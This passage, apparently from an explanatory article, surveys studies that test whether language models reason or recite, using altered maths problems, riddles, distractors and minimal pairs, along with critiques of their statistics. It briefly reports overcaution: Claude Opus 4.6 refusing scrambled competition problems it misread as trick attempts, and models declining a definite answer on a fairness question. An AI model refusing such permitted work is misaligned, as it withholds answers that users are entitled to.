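log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1,

while a permitted variant with 60, 40, 50 and 250 scores about 7.5. *LPDS* (2026), a later test built on the same 100 templates, adds names and objects but keeps the original number ranges, so it inherits the problem.

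Długosz and colleagues also retested 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for which variants came from which original. Eight showed a significant change in accuracy before any correction for running 20 tests. That many tests would produce about one false alarm on average even if no model had changed. In four of the eight, the effect was no longer significant after they allowed for the size of the numbers.

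They then reworded the worked examples in the prompt to look for causes. One small model, Phi-2, still did worse on the variants when it solved them in words, but not when it wrote a short program and a computer did the sums, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic rather than the method. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than repetition of learned patterns.

With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss a true drop of five points, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a model was unaffected. The critiques show that the evidence was too weak for a claim about all language models, and that some of the drop came from harder arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and left out the distractors.

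### Why fifty variants are not fifty questions

The 5,000 variants provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated problems would, because the 50 versions of Sophie's problem, for example, all require the same steps. A model will probably pass or fail most of them depending on whether it understands "bringing her total number of toys up to". After a few versions we know how the model handles this problem, and we learn little from the rest about how it handles others.

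The formula for the error of an estimated success rate shows how much this matters. As in the earlier example, suppose a model's success rates average 50% across problems, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the 5,000 questions were independent, the typical error of its overall score would be

√(0.25 / 5,000) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 points. With 100 templates and 50 variants of each, it is

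√((0.09 + 0.16/50) / 100) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points, more than four times as large.

A simple remedy is to calculate the change in accuracy for each template and see how much the 100 changes vary. Another is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on which templates the researchers chose. The program has to draw whole templates, with all their variants, because drawing individual variants would repeat the mistake of treating variants of the same template as independent.

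### When a distractor might matter

The drop in the distractor results was significant for every model, so luck can't explain it. But the added clauses may not have been irrelevant. Nearly every number in a school problem has a use, so a pupil might reasonably suppose that the small kiwis are mentioned because they don't count.

Other examples are harder to excuse. In one, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at current prices, and the question is how much he should pay now. The problem also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

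Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the distractor, before the question. Llama 3 8B still got only about 20% right. They took this as a sign of a deeper problem, but the result fits poorly with pattern-matching, because a model could have ignored the distractor by copying the method from the examples. The tiny Gemma 2B may have done that, since its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 48.3%.

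A replication from March 2026 looked at the ambiguity directly, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its distractor problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 problems. In one rejected problem, officials had reviewed some of a basketball player's three-point shots and confirmed them as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score. In one that was kept, the added clause was about days off in a month that the question didn't cover.

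On the full set of distractors, the replication found nearly the same drop as the original paper. On the subset of 117, the models lost between zero and two percentage points, too little to distinguish from no drop. This suggests the models had mostly been using information that a reasonable reader might also have used.

The replication has weaknesses. Its distractors may differ from Apple's, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of two or three points. Its two auditors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, were both language models, and they often disagreed. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the distractors and Claude Opus accepted 36%. Their agreement was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The replication detected no drop with either auditor's selection, but a language model may tend to call a clause irrelevant when language models can easily ignore it, so people should have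 checked the clauses too.

Another way to avoid ambiguity is to add sentences that plainly have nothing to do with the problem. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, did this with GSM8K. For example, they changed a problem about the profit on a house by adding that the owner runs 60 metres in each sprint. One such sentence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.3% to 94.3% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 97.4% to 95.7%. GPT-4o lost 32 points in Apple's test, so its much smaller loss here again suggests that ambiguity caused a large part of the original effect.

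Small models did much worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 94.1% to 84.5% with one added sentence, and to 67.3% when there were twice as many added sentences as original ones. When Sun and colleagues added only one sentence without numbers, it had little effect, so the numbers seem to have caused the drop. However, they took the sentences with numbers at random from other problems, and a few may have fitted the new problem by accident.

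Small models that reason before answering are less affected by distractors, but their accuracy still drops. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on school problems in Bengali and found that distractors lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points. One small model that only imitated worked examples fell by 40.7 points, from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most damaging distractors gave quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story.

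*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines attention in one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. A model's attention is the weight it gives to each earlier token when it produces the next. Qwen3-4B gave far more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This supports the idea that it was using the irrelevant information, though the heavy attention could also result from confusion that began elsewhere.

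### Alice's brother's sisters

Some variations use neither large numbers nor distractors and still cause large swings in performance. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a family riddle that they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

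They made four versions with different values of *N* and *M*, none above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Luck can't explain such a difference over that many attempts, and neither can the arithmetic, because the sums are easy. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models of that generation were right less than 40% of the time, and many were never right.

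Control questions about the same family helped narrow down the cause. These were how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the riddle, M + 1. Models that did very badly on the riddle did well on these questions, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. So the models could add one to a small number and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to do so when the question was how many sisters Alice's brother has.

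A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved the original riddle nearly every time, and also solved it when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on a version with both of them. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original, which they had published in May 2024, had leaked into its training data. To see whether leakage could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the riddle. It went from almost never solving most versions of the original to nearly always solving them, but it still failed the version with Alice and Bob. The experiment shows that leakage can produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude, which came out only a month after the riddle.

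The update for reasoning models used new versions of the puzzle, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. The table compares average scores on six variations of the friends problem with scores on MATH-500, the set of competition questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

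Reasoning models generally did better than the older kind of model, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and several others still varied widely when only the numbers changed. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier and averaged above 70% on the new puzzles. Contamination might explain their scores, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect their training data to check.

These riddles are better evidence of fragility than the variants in GSM-Symbolic, because their difficulty does seem to stay the same. But they are a handful of closely related puzzles, chosen because models do badly on them, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety as a key limitation. The newest models in the study date from 2025. The results show that a model can score 97% on competition mathematics and still fail when small numbers in a riddle change, but not that this is common or that current models do it.

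### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) kept the names and numbers in problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions but scrambled the text in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together word by word, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. In nearly every case, they explained in the prompt how to undo the change.

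GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Five open models did far worse, losing up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it misclassify the scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. A refusal is not evidence about whether a model can reason, so the 52% figure is misleading on its own.

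They argue that the changes keep the difficulty constant, because a person with pen and paper could decode the text. But decoding takes work, especially for a program that reads tokens instead of letters. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns, though the mathematics was identical. Decoding also uses up part of the model's 32,000-token limit, and the test counted an answer as wrong if the model reached that limit. The scores therefore measure decoding and mathematics together, which makes low scores much harder to interpret than high ones. High scores, like GPT-5.4's, are good evidence that a model does not depend on the familiar look of a problem.

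### Roundabout wording

Rewording a puzzle can lower a model's accuracy even when the logic is intended to stay the same. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a set of 1,108 questions made by rewriting puzzles about logic, family relations, number series and directions. Each rewritten puzzle was intended to be logically equivalent to the original. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 47% relative to its original level, GPT-5's by 27% and o4-mini's by about 21%. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 56%. Two students who took the test averaged up to 99% on both the original and the rewritten questions.

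Several of the examples that Borah and colleagues print are not equivalent, however:

- They replace "father" with "grandfather's only son", but a mother's father may also have an only son, who is an uncle.
- They replace an instruction to turn left with one to go west, which is the same only for someone facing north.
- They replace a plain statement that rain makes the ground wet with "The ground does not stay dry whenever it rains", which can also mean that it sometimes stays dry.

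Other rewrites add work. One turns a walk with two legs into a walk with six by adding detours that cancel out. Some replace each number in a series with its MD5 hash, a 32-character code that nobody can decode by reasoning, so a solver has to remember which number the code stands for or try numbers until one matches. In one such puzzle, GPT-5 decoded the hashes and correctly worked out that the missing number was 31, but gave the next number in the series, 141, as its answer.

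The students' high scores are a reason not to dismiss the whole test, since people evidently understood the questions. GPT-5's large drop on the logic puzzles, which have no hashes or detours, also deserves attention. But the scoring required answers to match the expected ones word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing, so it could mark a correct answer wrong for its phrasing. GPT-5 scored only 52% on the *original* family puzzles, which came from ordinary practice websites. Such a low score suggests a problem with the questions or the marking. LogiQAte is evidence that roundabout wording causes errors, but the size of its drops doesn't reliably measure how much models depend on familiar wording.

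### Rules for a fair variation

The disputed tests went wrong in a few recurring ways, which a tester can avoid by following some rules:

- **Keep the difficulty the same.** The variant should need the same steps in the same order. If new numbers force a different method, as some versions in the MATH-Perturb test do on purpose, the change is no longer one of surface.
- **Keep the numbers the same size.** The permitted ranges should surround the original numbers, and the intermediate results should have about as many digits as before.
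- **Add no ambiguity.** A distractor should be something that a careful reader would set aside, and a paraphrase should have only one meaning.
- **Watch for lucky numbers.** If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, a model that simply repeats the number of brothers gets the right answer, 4.
- **Have people check the variants.** At least two people who have not seen the answers should solve them. If people also do worse on the variants than on the originals, the variants are harder or less clear.

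Control questions also help identify why a model failed. If it fails a bus variant with larger numbers, the tester can ask for the sum alone. A wrong answer suggests the problem is arithmetic, while a right answer makes the wording or the method the likely cause.

A small difference in scores can be luck, even when the variants are fair. Suppose a chatbot gets the original bus problem right in ten attempts out of ten, and then gets eight out of ten variants right. If the variants were no harder for it than the original, two mistakes in twenty attempts would both fall among the variants about 24% of the time, so the difference may well be luck. If it gets only four variants right, the chance that all six mistakes would fall there is about 0.5%, and luck is a poor explanation. Even then, the result covers only one problem template.

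## Changing one fact so that the familiar answer is wrong

A model that has learned a recipe can handle new names and numbers as long as the recipe still works. A complementary test keeps the wording almost the same but changes one small fact, so that the right answer changes and the recipe fails. Researchers call the two versions a minimal pair.

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How is this possible? His horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, since Monday is three days after Friday. A solver who reasons from the facts will point this out, but one who only recognises the riddle may still answer that Friday is the horse's name.

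The test also makes wrong answers more informative, because a chatbot that is pattern-matching is likely to give the answer to the original problem. In the version of the bus problem where only half of the people who boarded at the first stop get off at the second, the right answer is 15. A chatbot that replies 14 has probably made a slip, while one that keeps replying 9 is probably solving the original problem.

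### The Riddle Riddle study

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one so that a literal answer would be correct. They gave both versions to nine models ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses, and asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night, and leaves on Sunday, but in the altered version he leaves on Monday.

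On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The study also gave each of 100 adults three riddles of each kind, and they did better on the altered ones.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
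| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on the original riddles and worst on the altered versions, so a demonstration with a well-known riddle would have been very misleading. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. Not all language models have this weakness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the altered versions.

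To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered twin were 24% lower. Remembering the original probably wouldn't hurt a model that worked out each version from its facts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still did well, so a model can know the old answer without being misled by it.

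Some of the pairs differ by more than one fact. One original question asks which of three doors is safest, and the answer is the door to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The altered version changes three years to three days, but it also replaces a burning room with an empty one. Some altered questions, such as how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board, are strange enough that a reader might reasonably suspect a trick. The scoring allowed for this by accepting inventive answers that were logically valid, and people given the same questions mostly took them literally.

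### Altered riddles in thinking mode

Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the 5,400 responses used thinking mode. They switched it off for one model, Qwen3.5, because its thinking responses kept timing out, and left the other eight on their default settings. The statement may not hold for Google's models, since other researchers class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a thinking model. The study tested the remaining models with almost no room to work through a problem, which leaves open how they would do if they thought first.

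Two 2025 studies tested thinking models on altered problems and got different results. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and used them to compare a thinking model with a non-thinking one from each of three companies.

| Company | Thinking model | Non-thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: 60% | GPT-4o: 30% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48% |
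| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46% |

OpenAI's o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. Thinking probably helped, but the two models in each row also differ in other ways. Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald.

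In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same model with and without long thinking. They used 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one pair, the original has two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25% of the altered problems with thinking and 27% without, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% and 21%. Both models did better on the original problems when they thought first, so thinking seems to have helped only where the usual method worked.

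Thinking can even lead a model to answer the familiar problem instead of the changed one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A non-reasoning model correctly answered that the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

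All these models are now old. Anyone testing a current chatbot should run both the original and the altered riddle in thinking mode before concluding from a wrong answer that it can't reason.

### Going to the car wash for a gift card

A model can get the car wash question right just by favouring driving, so the test needs a second version in which driving is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car is no longer needed and the distance is short, so the right answer is to walk. The model's answer will change if it was based on the need for the car, but not if the model always favours driving.

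They measure this with a quantity called selectivity. Call the unstated requirement a constraint, and call the option that satisfies it, such as driving, the constrained action. Then

selectivity = P(constrained action, when the constraint applies) − P(constrained action, when it does not).

A model that always chooses correctly has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every ordinary car wash question right. A model that answers by coin toss also has a selectivity of 0.

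Li and colleagues used this measure in CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. In July 2026 the researchers gave each version to ten models seven times. The models used their default reasoning settings and chose between two labelled options.

Take the results for Claude Opus 4.6. It chose the constrained action in 100% of trials when the constraint applied, and in 18.4% when it did not:

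selectivity = 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816.

Judged by its most common choice in each version, Claude switched correctly in 81 of the 100 scenarios and chose the constrained action in both versions of the other 19. Testing only the versions with a constraint would have given it a perfect score.

| | Constrained action when the constraint applied | Constrained action when it did not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
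| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| People who checked the scenarios | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

All ten models were more likely to apply a nonexistent constraint than to miss a real one. The viral car wash failure, in which a model misses a real constraint, is therefore unusual, but models still made this kind of mistake. When something had to be at the destination, as with the car, the models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on scenarios of this kind, while GPT-5.4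 was right 47% of the time. Some of the correct answers may be partly due to the original question being well known.

The human score in the last row is optimistic because the same people's ratings decided which scenarios went into CORE-100. A scenario qualified only if at least four of five raters agreed on the right action in each version, so at least 80% of raters chose the constrained action when the constraint applied and at most 20% chose it when it didn't. That alone guarantees a human selectivity of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. People who had no part in choosing the scenarios would probably score somewhat below 0.867, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may do better than people by more than the table shows.

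### Why the distance should not matter

Li and colleagues used a distance sweep to investigate why GPT-OSS-120B, unlike six other open models, favoured driving to the car wash. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

at each of 14 distances. The model favours walking when *s* is above zero and driving when it is below. They repeated the sweep with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible for short distances and driving for long ones.

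If a model treats having the car at the car wash as a requirement, *s* for the car wash should be below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected it to be roughly flat. But in all seven models it fell with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop. The goal of washing the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving.

| | Coffee shop, 10 m away | Car wash, 10 m away | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
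|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The purpose of the trip shifted GPT-OSS-120B away from walking slightly less than it shifted Qwen3-32B, which gave the wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it was only weakly biased toward walking to begin with, so a small shift was enough.

The slope alone is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues suggest. A car wash 10 km away gives two reasons to drive, so a sound reasoner might well be more confident of the answer than if it were 10 metres away. The models also couldn't write anything before answering, so the measurement captures their immediate preferences. But the CORE-100 results are consistent with the slope. On the scenarios where something had to be at the destination, GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly only 48% of the time.

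### Fixes that only move the default

If someone tests only the car wash question, any prompt that pushes a model towards the constrained action will look like an improvement. Li and colleagues told models to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was missing, and to check whether their answer would still work. With DeepSeek R1, this prompt hardly changed accuracy when the constraint applied. But when the constraint did not apply, the model chose the constrained action 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

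Jo's results with STAR have the same gap, because Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on a question where driving was right. Asking about the gift card under the same prompt would show whether Claude had become better at identifying the requirement or just more likely to recommend driving. A similar prompt, which asked models to break the goal into steps or resources, raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.06.

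Stating the missing fact helped the models that tended to overlook it. Li and colleagues compared adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" with adding an irrelevant one about the couch's grey cover. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one did. This suggests that the model often had trouble finding the constraint rather than using it. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the 1,145 requests with hidden obstacles, reached a similar conclusion. Models that had gone along with an impossible plan could often state the relevant common-sense fact when the question no longer looked like a planning task.

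The scoring can also introduce a bias. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of each scenario's original constraint when it marked some of the answers. When that constraint no longer applied, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no such errors when given only the question, the right answer for that version and the response.

### Competition problems that need a new method

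A small change in the wording of a math problem can make the usual method fail. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained doctoral students write two variants of each of 279 hard competition problems. The original method still worked on the simple variant, but the hard one needed a different approach.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

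The hard variant puts the presenters in order. It asks for the probability that the first and second presenters are neighbours and that the second and third are too. The three must again be in consecutive seats, but now the middle person also has to present second. That happens in 2 of the 6 possible orders, so the answer is

1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that all three had to sit consecutively, but did not account for their order and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts.

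| Model | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The hard variants were also meant to be more difficult than the originals, so the drop in the last column doesn't measure memorisation. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed only about eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. Some of those cases are convincing. One variant required the *smallest* whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original required all of them. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave the kind of answer the original required, "10 and 13".

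These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and even then the better ones solved more than three quarters of the hard variants. A model that could only repeat learned methods should have done much worse.

### Puzzles about what other people know

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) took a classic puzzle about muddy children and changed its story and its logic separately. Each child can see every forehead except their own, and their father announces that at least one is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. With two children, one of them muddy, the muddy child sees a clean forehead and knows at once that their own is muddy. The clean child hears this answer and works out that their own is clean.

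A short formula covers larger groups. If the father says that at least *q* children are muddy and *k* really are, the muddy children will know they are muddy in round *k* − *q* + 1. With three muddy children and "at least one", that is round 3. A model that has learned the formula can use it without working out what each child knows.

The formula works only because everyone can see everyone else. In the altered puzzles, each person sees only some of the others, chosen at random. Ten people hear that at least eight of them have the mark, which leaves

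45 + 10 + 1 = 56

possible combinations. A solver then has to eliminate the combinations that don't fit who knew what in each round. Gabay and colleagues used three classic stories and four new ones, including one about gymnasts waiting to hear whether they had reached a final. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine performance on puzzles whose answer is "yes" with performance on those whose answer is "no".

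| Model | Usual rule, classic stories | Usual rule, new stories | Altered rule, classic stories | Altered rule, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story but keeping the usual rule made almost no difference, so these models hadn't just memorised a tale about muddy children. Changing who could see whom lowered their scores much more. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models had been matching the puzzle to a known type of solution. But the altered puzzles also require far more work, which could explain the large drop by itself. GPT-5's results are better evidence of matching, because under the altered rule it did worse with a classic story than with a new one, although the logic was identical.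 This suggests that the familiar story prompted the familiar solution.

Gabay and colleagues left several models out of the main results because they failed the basic puzzle. One was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 46%, slightly below the roughly 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no". The prompt required the answer on the first line and the explanation afterwards, so a model that wasn't in thinking mode couldn't write out any reasoning before answering. The low score probably reflects the format more than Claude's ability.

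### Base 9 and shuffled alphabets

Another way to defeat a memorised answer is to change a rule that people normally take for granted. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, start with 7 + 2, which is nine, so write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, which gives

27 + 62 = 100.

The ordinary answer, 89, isn't valid in base 9, which has no digit 9. A chatbot that replies 89 has ignored the rule, while one that replies 101 has probably tried to follow it and made a mistake.

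*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes tests of two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The researchers also asked each model which number comes after a given one, to check that it understood the base. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises the results on several such altered tasks as a consistent and substantial drop in performance, even though the models understood the instructions. The drop does not prove that the models were reciting, because people who understand base 9 would also make more mistakes in it than in base 10, from lack of practice. Extra thinking seems to help with this kind of task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that reasoning models did too little thinking by default on counterfactual arithmetic, and did better when they went back over their steps.

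The dispute over letter puzzles, in which Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, is about the same difficulty. Suppose an invented alphabet begins

x y l k w b f

and the puzzle is "if x y l becomes x y k, what does k w b become?" The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is k w f. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer k w c.

The models Lewis and Mitchell tested did poorly on such puzzles, but Webb and colleagues attributed the errors to counting rather than analogy. The check used for base 9 would help to settle this. A tester can first ask which letter follows *b* in the new alphabet, and count only the puzzles where the model gets this right, since the others don't test analogy. If the model still answers k w c, it can identify the next letter but isn't applying the rule in the puzzle.

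### Trick questions and typing errors

People fall for trick questions too. In the Riddle Riddle study, they got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong, and more than a quarter of the people polled about the car wash chose walking. So one such mistake doesn't prove that a solver can't reason. Evaluators have to compare how often people and models get the same questions wrong, and should also compare the kinds of mistakes they make. The models used an inventive reading on 49.7% of altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people.

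Fascendini and colleagues accept that it may be statistically sensible to expect a trick in something that looks like a riddle, but they reply that a model which does so is still responding to how the question looks rather than to what it requires. That is a fair description of the model's method, but the error is less damning because a habit that works on nearly every riddle people really ask is a reasonable default. The important question is whether the model can drop that habit when the facts are plain.

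A model might also mistake the altered fact for a typo. Someone who asks when two cars driving in opposite directions will meet has quite possibly written the wrong word, and a helpful assistant might answer the question they seem to have meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling models that the problems contained no errors and to follow the literal wording. OpenAI's o1 improved from 30% to 41% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 from 23% to 26%. Across all the models, the gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 percentage points to 47. Mistaking altered facts for typos therefore explains some of the failures, but apparently not most of them.

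With the instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the instruction often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for instance, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to give a definite answer. It is better to make the change unmistakable in the problem itself, for example by adding that the cars get further apart all the time.

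It also matters whether the model's answer discloses a change to the question. One of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles puts three ants on the corners of a triangle and has them all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all go the same way, so the chance of a collision is zero. Several models gave 3/4, the answer to the usual puzzle in which each ant chooses its own direction. One of them included a note that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A user can see and correct that assumption, so it should count as a different kind of error from solving the wrong problem without disclosing the change.

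Failure rates on altered puzzles can also be misleading, because people often select puzzles that models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reproduces the instructions for one collection, which told puzzle writers to make a famous puzzle trivial, check that large models still gave the old answer, and try another change if the models did not. In one example, someone walks past 100 closed lockers and opens every one, and the question is how many are open at the end.

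### Trying it on the bus problem

The bus problem and its altered version make a good minimal pair, because the numbers stay the same and the arithmetic is no harder. It makes sense to ask separately how many people get off at the second stop. A chatbot that says 3 has understood the change.

Suppose a chatbot answers the original problem correctly in all ten attempts but the altered version in only two of ten. That gap is very unlikely to be luck. If the eight wrong answers are all 9, the answer to the original, the chatbot is almost certainly solving the old problem. If they are scattered between 12 and 18, it is probably using the changed fact but making mistakes.

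Success on both versions is strong evidence against a fixed answer, because no single reply is right for both. It is weaker evidence against a recipe, because the chatbot may have learned one for each version. Altered riddles spread online too, and a later model may have been trained on text saying that the cowboy left on Monday. A tester therefore needs several new pairs, and should always include the original versions, because a chatbot trained on altered riddles may give the literal answer even when the horse is called Friday.

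## Adding steps to the problem

If a chatbot gets both versions of the bus problem right, it has followed a bus through two stops, and the tester can next add more. A model that applies a general procedure should cope with a longer route and only gradually make more mistakes, while one that relies on familiar cases should fail when the route no longer resembles them. But each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake, so the tester first has to work out how much accuracy would fall from those mistakes alone.

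### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting *n* steps right is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, it will finish a 100-step problem

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time will solve the ten-disk puzzle in

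0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

of attempts. It would fail nearly two times in three, although it had the right procedure and almost always applied it correctly.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level *s*:

n = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps for a model that is 99% accurate per step and 693 steps for one that is 99.9% accurate. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

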